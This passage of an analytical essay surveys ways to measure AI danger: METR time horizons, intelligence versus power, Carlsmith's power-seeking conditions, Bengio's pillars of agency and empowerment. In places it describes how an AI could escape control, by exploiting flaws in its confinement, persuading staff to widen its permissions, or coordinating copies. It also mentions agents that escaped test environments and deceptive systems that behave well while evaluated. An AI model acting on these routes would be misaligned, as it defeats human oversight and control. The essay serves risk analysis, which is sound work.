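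The profile does not measure strategic skill. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human Go players, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score, it is the lowest on every dimension except autonomy, though it is the only one designed solely to beat an opponent. These scores are a reasonable judgement of AlphaGo's danger, since the program can only affect a Go board. But if a system were just as good at outmanoeuvring security teams, that skill would not raise its score on any of the four scales.

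Assigning the levels also takes judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, a level defined by the ability to break a complex goal into subgoals, but they write that it lacks the reasoning to do this when the goal is complex enough. They acknowledge that researchers still need consistent ways to measure all four dimensions.

### METR's time horizon

One proxy that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for goal complexity is the length of the tasks a system can complete, judged by human effort. The nearest working measurement is the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit organisation, uses to evaluate AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has three steps:

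1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. Its length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

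where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The system then succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, which makes its 80% horizon only 3 hours.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a system can work alone. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks that nobody can easily split up. The horizon therefore comes closer to measuring the complexity of a plan than the complexity of a goal or an environment.

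Horizons grew so quickly in 2026 that METR began to run out of tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test the newer model. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

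METR published new measurements on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

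A tenfold gain in time horizon does not always mean the same thing, even though horizons are measured in hours. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The absolute numbers are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

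Like Goertzel, METR faces the problem of choosing weights. After changing its tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the change had highlighted the importance of defining which tasks it wants to measure performance on. Most of the tasks on its time-horizon page are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within these three fields, a single horizon doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

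The tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap suggests that success on well-specified tasks carries over poorly to messier work, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam extrapolated the estimates from a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks.

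The tasks on METR's time-horizon page lack an opponent, which is their most important omission for the question of control. METR designed them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, which leaves little room for a person who notices what the agent is doing and changes tactics. Even a cybersecurity task of this kind is more like picking a lock than robbing a bank with guards inside. The length of a task also doesn't show how much it matters in a conflict. A skilled fraudster might need ten minutes to talk somebody out of a password, while a translator might need a month for a novel. A long horizon is still some reason for concern, since escaping human control could require many hours of skilled technical work, and a long horizon shows that a system may be able to do that work when nobody is trying to stop it.

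### Intelligence before there are goals

Goertzel's formula and METR's time horizon both start with an agent, an environment and a goal already in place. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this leaves out the more basic part of intelligence. Some process has to separate an agent from its surroundings and give it a point of view from which some outcomes are better than others. They call this process, through which agents and goals take shape, open-ended intelligence, and argue that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, well before solving them. A baby learning to talk, for example, doesn't begin with a well-defined problem.

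They also claim that the usual definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, whose goals may form only as they interact. This goes too far, because an environment in these formulas can respond to everything the agent has done, so it can contain an opponent who learns and changes its mind. The problem with two AIXIs doesn't arise with a human opponent.

A defender of Goertzel's definition can accept most of the rest. A researcher can score an agent today and again next year without explaining how it changed, just as a doctor can measure a child's height without explaining growth. Goertzel himself seems comfortable with both measuring intelligence and treating it as open-ended. He calls Weinbaum's work on open-ended intelligence "beautiful and broad", presents the formulas as one of several ways to quantify intelligence, and rejects the idea that a real general intelligence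 maximises a single fixed function. He also expects that advanced systems will need to be able to revise their own goals.

This reply works for measuring ability but less well for measuring danger. In Goertzel's formula, the agent receives its goals from outside, and its score depends on how well it pursues them. If the agent later replaced those goals with its own, it could become much more dangerous while keeping the same score, because its ability to achieve the assigned goals might not change.

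METR's November update offers a little evidence on how well current models form problems. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth asking, so the result fits Weinbaum and Veitas's distinction between forming problems and solving them. But the evidence covers only one kind of research work, and a system that someone has given a harmful goal doesn't need to come up with one.

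The question of what counts as the agent is harder to set aside. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model that share notes and divide up the work, a researcher could score one copy, all thousand together, or the company including its staff. The three scores could be very different, and people trying to regain control of the AI might face any of the three.

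## The view that power matters, not intelligence

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model decides whether they can reach its bank accounts or only a test server. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think decisions like this matter more for human control than how intelligent the copies are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and write that power, rather than intelligence, is "the property at stake".

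"AI as Normal Technology" counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. It predicts that AI will remain a tool that people control.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power. One can exist without the other. For example, a retired general may know as much about strategy as ever but no longer has an army.

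Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today differ little in their biology from people who lived before farming or writing, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. The two write that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, and conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

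Chess is an awkward case for this conclusion. A person who teams up with a strong chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to speed, which they think is decisive in few real-world tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are good tests of their view, because both skills would help a system gain power. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it looks, though. Narayanan and Kapoor object to an evaluation that measured whether language models could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

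A bigger problem is that AI strengthens people in a conflict only if it is on their side, and in a conflict over control, their assistant might be a copy of the opponent. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a more cautious comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She suggests that people with AI tools might come close to an autonomous AI on large, one-off tasks, much as someone making a big financial decision has time to fetch a calculator. But she thinks the autonomous system would have the advantage in fast-changing strategic situations, and a fight over control could well be one.

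### Control by limiting power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step and try to make sure that powerful systems won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

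Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come largely from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about power.

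Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They stress that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard". In a footnote, however, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively.

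The phrase "not particularly hard" looks overconfident after 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and caused real damage. People did not lose control of AI as a result, but restricting a system's access evidently takes more care than some developers took.

Intelligence and power are also less separate than this view suggests, because a capable system may be able to get access for itself. It could find a flaw in the software that confines it, or persuade an employee to change its permissions. So even if power causes the damage, people need to know a system's capabilities to decide how strong its restrictions should be. Current power is also a poor warning sign. Researchers have proposed formal measures of an agent's influence, but a system on an isolated server has almost no influence, whatever it could do once connected.

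Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. A deceptive system would behave well at that stage too. They regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals. Much of their case depends on whether those advantages last as systems become more capable.

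### Presidents and physicists

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reaches a similar view by considering two definitions of intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) first defines it as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are the most intelligent people today. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, it predicts power poorly, since physicists don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power is even less correlated with abstract reasoning than with height, though he offers no data.

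Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions, because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

The example of Stalin doesn't refute universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's metric averages performance over many environments, and hardly any of them contain a Soviet state for the agent to run. Stalin's score would depend on how he did in many unfamiliar situations without his office. But this also makes the metric less useful for judging danger, because it leaves out authority, which on Patel's account largely decides who gets their way.

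The example of the physicists is weaker. Even if the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, intelligence could still make it much easier to gain power. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast website asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Some arithmetic makes the same point. Suppose that power and intelligence both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4. People in the top 1% for power are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean for power, so their average intelligence is

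0.4 × 2.67 ≈ 1.07

standard deviations above the mean. About one person in seven scores higher than that. A world in which intelligence helps considerably would therefore still have plenty of physicists who are cleverer than the president.

Patel also says that AI systems are getting smarter mainly by practising economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. He doesn't deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

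His forecasts have since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of how fast he thinks AI can speed up AI research, which is a separate matter from where power comes from. But the new forecast does weaken his point about training. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls current systems narrow, but expects their successors to be on track to become better than people at everything, which would include campaigning, negotiating and earning trust.

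Others already make forecasts about power directly. According to Patel's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year if there is no slowdown.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and stronger for their size, but their brains are only about a third as large. They survive where people let them. A modest change in the brain, over a few million years, seems to have produced an enormous difference in power. If AI systems come to exceed human intelligence by a similar margin, they might have similar power over people. On this view, nobody needs to say exactly how the systems would win, since no chimpanzee could have foreseen rifles or logging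 companies.

The main objection is that humans became powerful long after they became intelligent. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and started farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time in between, they lived in small groups with little control over chimpanzees or much else. Their power took off as each generation passed more knowledge to the next, without noticeable growth in their brains. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without a society gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of ordinary intelligence today. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice all day, while Bob can order drinks shipped from other continents.

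The objection is a good one, but it can be taken too far. Well before farming, people with fire and spears had spread across most of the world and probably helped drive many large animals to extinction. Chimpanzees had just as long to accumulate culture, but they never built much on the few techniques they pass on, such as cracking nuts with stones. Something about human minds made the accumulation possible, whether general intelligence or a more specific talent for language and imitation.

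The comparison supports the idea that a difference between minds can eventually lead to a vast difference in power. It doesn't show that each further step in intelligence brings more power, or that one very intelligent individual can beat a society. Among other species, the more intelligent one doesn't always rule the less intelligent one, and Grace gives the example of elephants and gnats.

Unlike early humans, AI systems can read much of what people have written, so they wouldn't have to start with Alice's rope. Grace guesses that they will absorb this shared knowledge and coordinate better than people do, and that her correction therefore leaves them at least as likely to outperform humans. On the other hand, humans design AI systems and choose which tools to give them, which is control that chimpanzees never had over the first humans.

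Grace's argument does count against the scenario in which a single system, somewhat more intelligent than a person, quickly defeats everybody. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Somebody twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of the technology that already exists, but doesn't get to use technology that is twice as good.

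Grace allows an exception in a footnote. If several people can solve a level 9 mathematics problem but nobody can solve a level 10, the first AI to solve a level 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it has overtaken all of humanity. This exception must have seemed minor in 2022. In 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and Patel says it took 88 hours. The exception would matter in a conflict that depended on solving a problem of this type, such as finding a flaw in security software that every human expert had missed, but it would matter much less if the system had to win an election.

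### Cognitive ability and success among people

Some of the best data on individuals come from Nordic armies, which tested the cognitive ability of most young men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. The two were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

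The plateau doesn't appear in the Finnish data. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with at least 336,000 Finnish conscripts, also measuring earnings at ages 35 to 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries' curves look very similar. Above that point, the Finnish curve gets steeper. The top 1% of Finnish earners had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. The two countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, or some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried very hard on the test.

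Despite this disagreement, the best-paid men in both countries had good but not extraordinary scores. One standard deviation above the mean is about the 84th percentile on a bell curve, close to the Finnish figure. Both results are about what the made-up correlation of 0.4 would produce.

Terviö also looked at how average earnings vary with test scores, which is the more relevant direction here because the risk argument is about what intelligence leads to. Average earnings rose with test scores all the way up, and a little faster near the top. The Finnish army also tested conscripts for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and those scores had almost the same relationship with earnings. This fits the view that success depends on more than reasoning.

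Pay is not the same as power, since a member of parliament may earn less than an orthodontist but have more power. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the Swedish study covered only cognitive skills and only men in one country. Grace's evidence is broader but rougher. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, elected representatives are only slightly smarter than the public, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, "isn't a major force in the world".

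Intelligence may matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. Patel thinks this is because people in smarter societies cooperate and save more, and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain acquire an empire.

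The national comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because individual luck tends to cancel out in a national average, which can make a correlation look stronger. Wealth also pays for schooling and health care, which raise test scores, so wealth is partly a cause of high scores. If Jones is right, though, the finding isn't reassuring about AI, because developers can produce a large group of capable systems by copying one.

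### The narrow range of human ability

All these studies compare people with other people. Among adults aged 30 to 32, age barely predicts who would win a wrestling match, but that doesn't mean a toddler would have a fair chance against them. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website made this objection to Patel, suggesting that the gap between people and superintelligent systems might be more like the gap between lions and humans. The Swedish and Finnish curves can't settle the matter, because one flattens at the top and the other steepens, and neither includes anyone far beyond the human range.

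Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. Her example is chess, where players' Elo ratings rise when they win, fall when they lose, and can be used to predict the results of matches. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. She roughly estimates that an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Chess programs also took about four decades to go from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997. If AI systems take that long to cross the human range in other skills, people will have time to notice and respond.

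The example also shows how much a large gap in skill can matter. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is D points behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. For a gap of 2,000, that comes to about one point in 100,000 games. Chess suits the better player unusually well, because both sides start with the same pieces. And being world champion gives a player no special authority away from the board.

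### Copies and delegated authority

People already have most of the money, weapons and legal authority, so an AI system would have to gain power from a weak position. Grace imagines that Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more control overall. Grace knows of no reason to think that Charlotte's share of control must grow over time.

One possible reason is that Charlotte gets better returns on her resources. Suppose she starts with 1 unit and David with 99. If hers grow by 10% a year and his by 3%, she catches up in about 70 years. If hers grow by 50% a year, it takes about 12. But intelligence might not raise returns that much, and David could notice what was happening and change the rules.

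Copying could help AI systems gain power faster. Patel argues that people rely on others to get things done, which is why authority and trust matter so much to them. A reader replied that a superintelligent system could give the work to new instances of itself, which would share its aims. Another pointed out that AI systems can share memories and communicate more easily with each other than with people. Patel had stressed the collective advantages of AI in an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He now expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink everybody.

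Grace argues that the outcome of running many copies of an AI depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it goes towards gaining power for themselves. If AI systems did as much work as a million people but spent only a thousandth of it on such schemes, that would equal a thousand people plotting full time, which is worrying but far fewer than a million. The copies would also need computers to run on, and at first other people would own those.

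Grace therefore thinks a lot depends on what people choose to allow. A person's power in society depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. AI systems might get no legal rights, and their owners would probably keep the income from their work. Employers also have reason to distrust workers whose values they can't check. Still, one of her own scenarios includes a constant risk that people will willingly hand power to AI systems that make moving claims to be an oppressed minority.

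People might also hand power to AI for more ordinary reasons. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, describes the view that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice, and says that more of the key people building AI hold this view than most of us realise. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports that Teslo, a scientist and writer, described an engineer at an AI lab who expected humans to cede control eventually. These anecdotes don't show how common the view is. But if people do hand over authority, a system wouldn't have to outwit anyone to get it and might only need to be useful.

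Narayanan and Kapoor expect any such handover to be slow, because organisations take decades to absorb new technology and poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that safety concerns and institutions slow adoption, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. The business argument is also weaker for reliable systems. A company has good reason to drop a system that keeps making mistakes, but if a system is right year after year, managers will be tempted to stop checking its work.

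Grace shows that much of the basic argument for AI risk still holds if you replace "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, but people mostly keep them under control. One explanation she considers is that corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. The automated firms that Patel expects would have far fewer employees who could refuse an order.

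## The view that danger needs strategic skill, access and goals together

Some researchers think an AI system becomes dangerous only when it has several properties at once, such as strategic skill, access to resources and goals that people oppose. An automated firm could have money, authority and no employees left to refuse an order, but to threaten human control it would also have to plan well against people trying to stop it and pursue something they opposed. On their view, a very high score for one property can't make up for the absence of another, so the scores shouldn't be averaged.

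### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world when done very well. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
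- **Strategic awareness.** The model it plans with is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people. It could work out the effects of having more computing power, or of trying to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could.

A high general score doesn't guarantee the strategic skill, access or goals that would make an AI dangerous. A system could have a very high average because it beats everybody at translating languages, identifying birds and a hundred similar tasks, yet lack advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Another system could have that capability despite being mediocre at nearly everything except hacking. Carlsmith adds that the skills that give power can change dramatically as society and technology change.

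Test scores don't show whether a model is planning either. If a language model writes an excellent business plan on request, Carlsmith counts this as agentic planning only if the model produces the text to advance some objective, and the text could be the same either way. AlphaGo does plan, but it models only the Go board, so it could improve at Go indefinitely without learning that it has a power switch.

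Carlsmith leans towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and doubts that any capability threshold is both. Access isn't among the three conditions, so a system that can only answer questions could meet them all. Goals come in later in the argument, as the claim that some of these systems will seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at about 5%. Dividing one by the other gives a chance of catastrophe of only about 8% even if the systems can be built. (Carlsmith raised the 5% to more than 10% a year later.)

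Goals matter so much in this argument because they determine whether an AI system will work against efforts to contain the harm it causes. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith argues that an AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people try to correct it.

### Taking away one of the three

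In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars of agency": intelligence (by which they mean knowledge and the ability to reason with it), affordances (their word for access) and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

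This view uses a broad definition of goal-directedness. A program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous has no goal if it has only learned how likely each label is. If its designers give the "cancerous" label double weight, it has a preference and counts as goal-directed. That preference threatens nobody, so you can't tell much about a system's danger from the fact that it has a goal unless you also know whose interests the goal conflicts with. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goal in this sense, but further training usually gives it goals, and instructions in the prompt can too.

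Bengio and colleagues want to build Scientist AI, a system that would be very intelligent but lack the other two pillars, access and goals, as far as possible. It would generate theories to explain its data and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It would have no lasting goals, and its only "actions" would be to compute those probabilities. By their own argument, removing one pillar should be enough, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and they want a backup.

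If the design worked, Scientist AI could know more than any other system and still be safer than a mediocre agent with access to a bank account. It would probably score poorly on universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's metric, because it wouldn't pursue rewards. The metric combines knowing about the world with acting to get something from it, while Bengio and colleagues separate the two.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a weakness in their proposal. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and have another program carry out the answers. The combination would have all three pillars, although nobody had changed the model. Someone could also ask it to help design a weapon, with the user supplying the goals and the access. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to check for dangerous answers, and they acknowledge that technical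 safeguards also need to be backed by laws and treaties.

An AI can also be dangerous with very little intelligence. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that the existential threat is "super-power", not "super-intelligence", and that it would come from giving a system well below human intelligence control of something powerful enough to destroy us. A crude program with authority to launch nuclear missiles might start a war over a faulty radar reading, without outwitting anyone. Bengio and colleagues' claim is more convincing for systems that resist correction than for disasters in general, and their word "most" allows for such exceptions.

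Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a longer list for the case of a system acting by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They write the list with plus signs but warn that these don't mean numerical addition. A small example shows why the warning matters. Score two systems from 0 to 1 on skill, access and conflicting goals:

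| System | Skill | Access | Conflicting goals | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but sealed off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Moderate on everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 |

The average puts the sealed system first, and the product puts it last. The product is also a single number, so danger can require several conditions and still be ranked. But the ranking would be of particular deployments, and the same model could appear near the top in one deployment and at the bottom in another. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject a universal product, because the factors matter differently in different cases. For instance, a person who misuses an AI system can do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy.

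### Skill against organised opponents

The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats strategic skill as the decisive ability. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what people and groups will do, persuading and manipulating them, delegating, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years while adjusting the plan as things change. The essay claims that AI agents won't pose existential risks before they reach roughly human level at strategic action, and that the risks will probably follow soon after.

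An agent like that wouldn't need to be good at everything. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube, it could pay somebody who could. A system that outperformed people in every domain would also be better at strategy, by definition, but it might arrive later if some of the irrelevant skills prove harder for AI. In principle, an AI that improved itself through rapid research could also become a superb engineer without becoming a superb politician, because it would get little practice with real people, though the essay describes this as implausible.

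One reader objected that a small agent on a laptop, with bad goals and no restrictions, wouldn't mean that humanity had lost. The reply was that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman unless it has the resources to rival the most capable groups of people. By this standard, an agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has zero strategic power, however clever it is. So the essay's milestone includes access as well as skill. The two are probably better kept apart, because an administrator can cancel a password in seconds but nobody can remove a model's talent for persuasion that quickly.

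Another reader pointed out that the standard moves. If people keep getting better AI tools, the best human groups get better as well, and AI agents might never overtake them. The essay's author accepted this as a possibility but expected AI systems to be able to use most of the same improvements. Sienicki and Sienicki write the comparison as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate G. The formula is still a useful reminder that an unchanged model becomes more dangerous if the people guarding it get worse at their jobs.

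Beating the best group of humans is also different from beating humanity. A system could outthink every individual and every company and still lose to governments that acted together. But a much weaker system might win if people noticed late, disagreed about what to do and used only a fraction of their strength.

### Power-intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) includes other agents in its definition of danger, arguing that the usual concept of AGI ignores how an agent's abilities and behaviour depend on the agents around it. It instead defines power-intelligence, an agent's capacity to exert influence over a "resemblance class", which is a set of similar environments that each contain several agents. Auctions for mobile-phone licences might form such a class, since the bidders differ but the situation is much the same. Legg and Hutter's average, by contrast, covers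 every computable environment, most of which have no other significant agents.

Under this definition, high power-intelligence makes an AI dangerous only if the relations between the agents might also reward harming others. The article examines several types of relation, including competition, dependence and complementarity. For example, AI systems currently depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so a system that wanted to keep running would have a reason not to harm those people. If robots could do all of that work, the reason would disappear, and the system could become dangerous without any change in its power-intelligence.

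Power-intelligence could rank agents once someone had chosen a class of environments and a way to compare influence within it. The order might change with the class, because an agent that dominates auctions may have no influence in a parliament. Danger is harder to rank because it combines an agent's influence with how much it stands to gain from doing harm. If one agent has slightly more influence and another has slightly more to gain, the definition needs a further rule to decide which is more dangerous.

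Even influence can be hard to rank. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantial information about its final goals. For example, a million dollars gives you more power than a pass to a company's server room if you want to buy a house, but possibly less if you want to copy the company's files.

### Empowerment

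Researchers do have one exact measure of influence that doesn't mention goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define an agent's empowerment as the most information it could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own later observations. They had living things in mind. Sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase the number of options available. In symbols,

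E = max I(A; S),

where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

An agent with two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off, has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons always work. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the buttons have no effect, it is 0.

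*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that, when control is perfect, an agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Suppose an AI model can use a network connection to produce any of 1,024 distinguishable outcomes. It has 10 bits of empowerment, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If somebody cuts the connection so that only one outcome remains, its empowerment falls to 0 bits, but its score on a mathematics test stays the same.

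Empowerment is designed to exclude skill. Klyubin and colleagues describe removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, here the body. A genius and a toddler at the same keyboard therefore have the same empowerment. It is close to a pure measure of access, as a written exam is of skill.

Empowerment is flawed as a measure of danger because it counts outcomes regardless of how much they matter. Choosing among 1,024 desktop wallpapers counts as 10 bits, while a switch that turns a hospital's electricity on or off counts as 1. Empowerment also includes only effects that the agent can observe later, so an agent's ability to delete a company's backups would add nothing to its score if it could never see the result. The score also depends on how far ahead the measure extends, so a horizon of ten steps excludes any effect that takes eleven.

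*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a variant of empowerment that takes skill into account. This "effective empowerment" measures how much information an agent's actual choices carry about later states, instead of the most that any choices could carry. In one test, a language model moved around a small grid. Its effective empowerment was very low when immovable boxes enclosed it, higher when there was a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. Adding more boxes, or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, reduced the share of theoretically available empowerment that the agent achieved, and its performance fell at the same time.

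Song and colleagues also tested agents that browsed websites and used software tools, and found a strong correlation between effective empowerment and average task success. Logging in with a valid account raised an agent's effective empowerment, as expected, since the measure responds to access as well as skill. They suggest using the measure to spot pivotal moments in an agent's behaviour. That seems more promising than using it to rank agents by danger.

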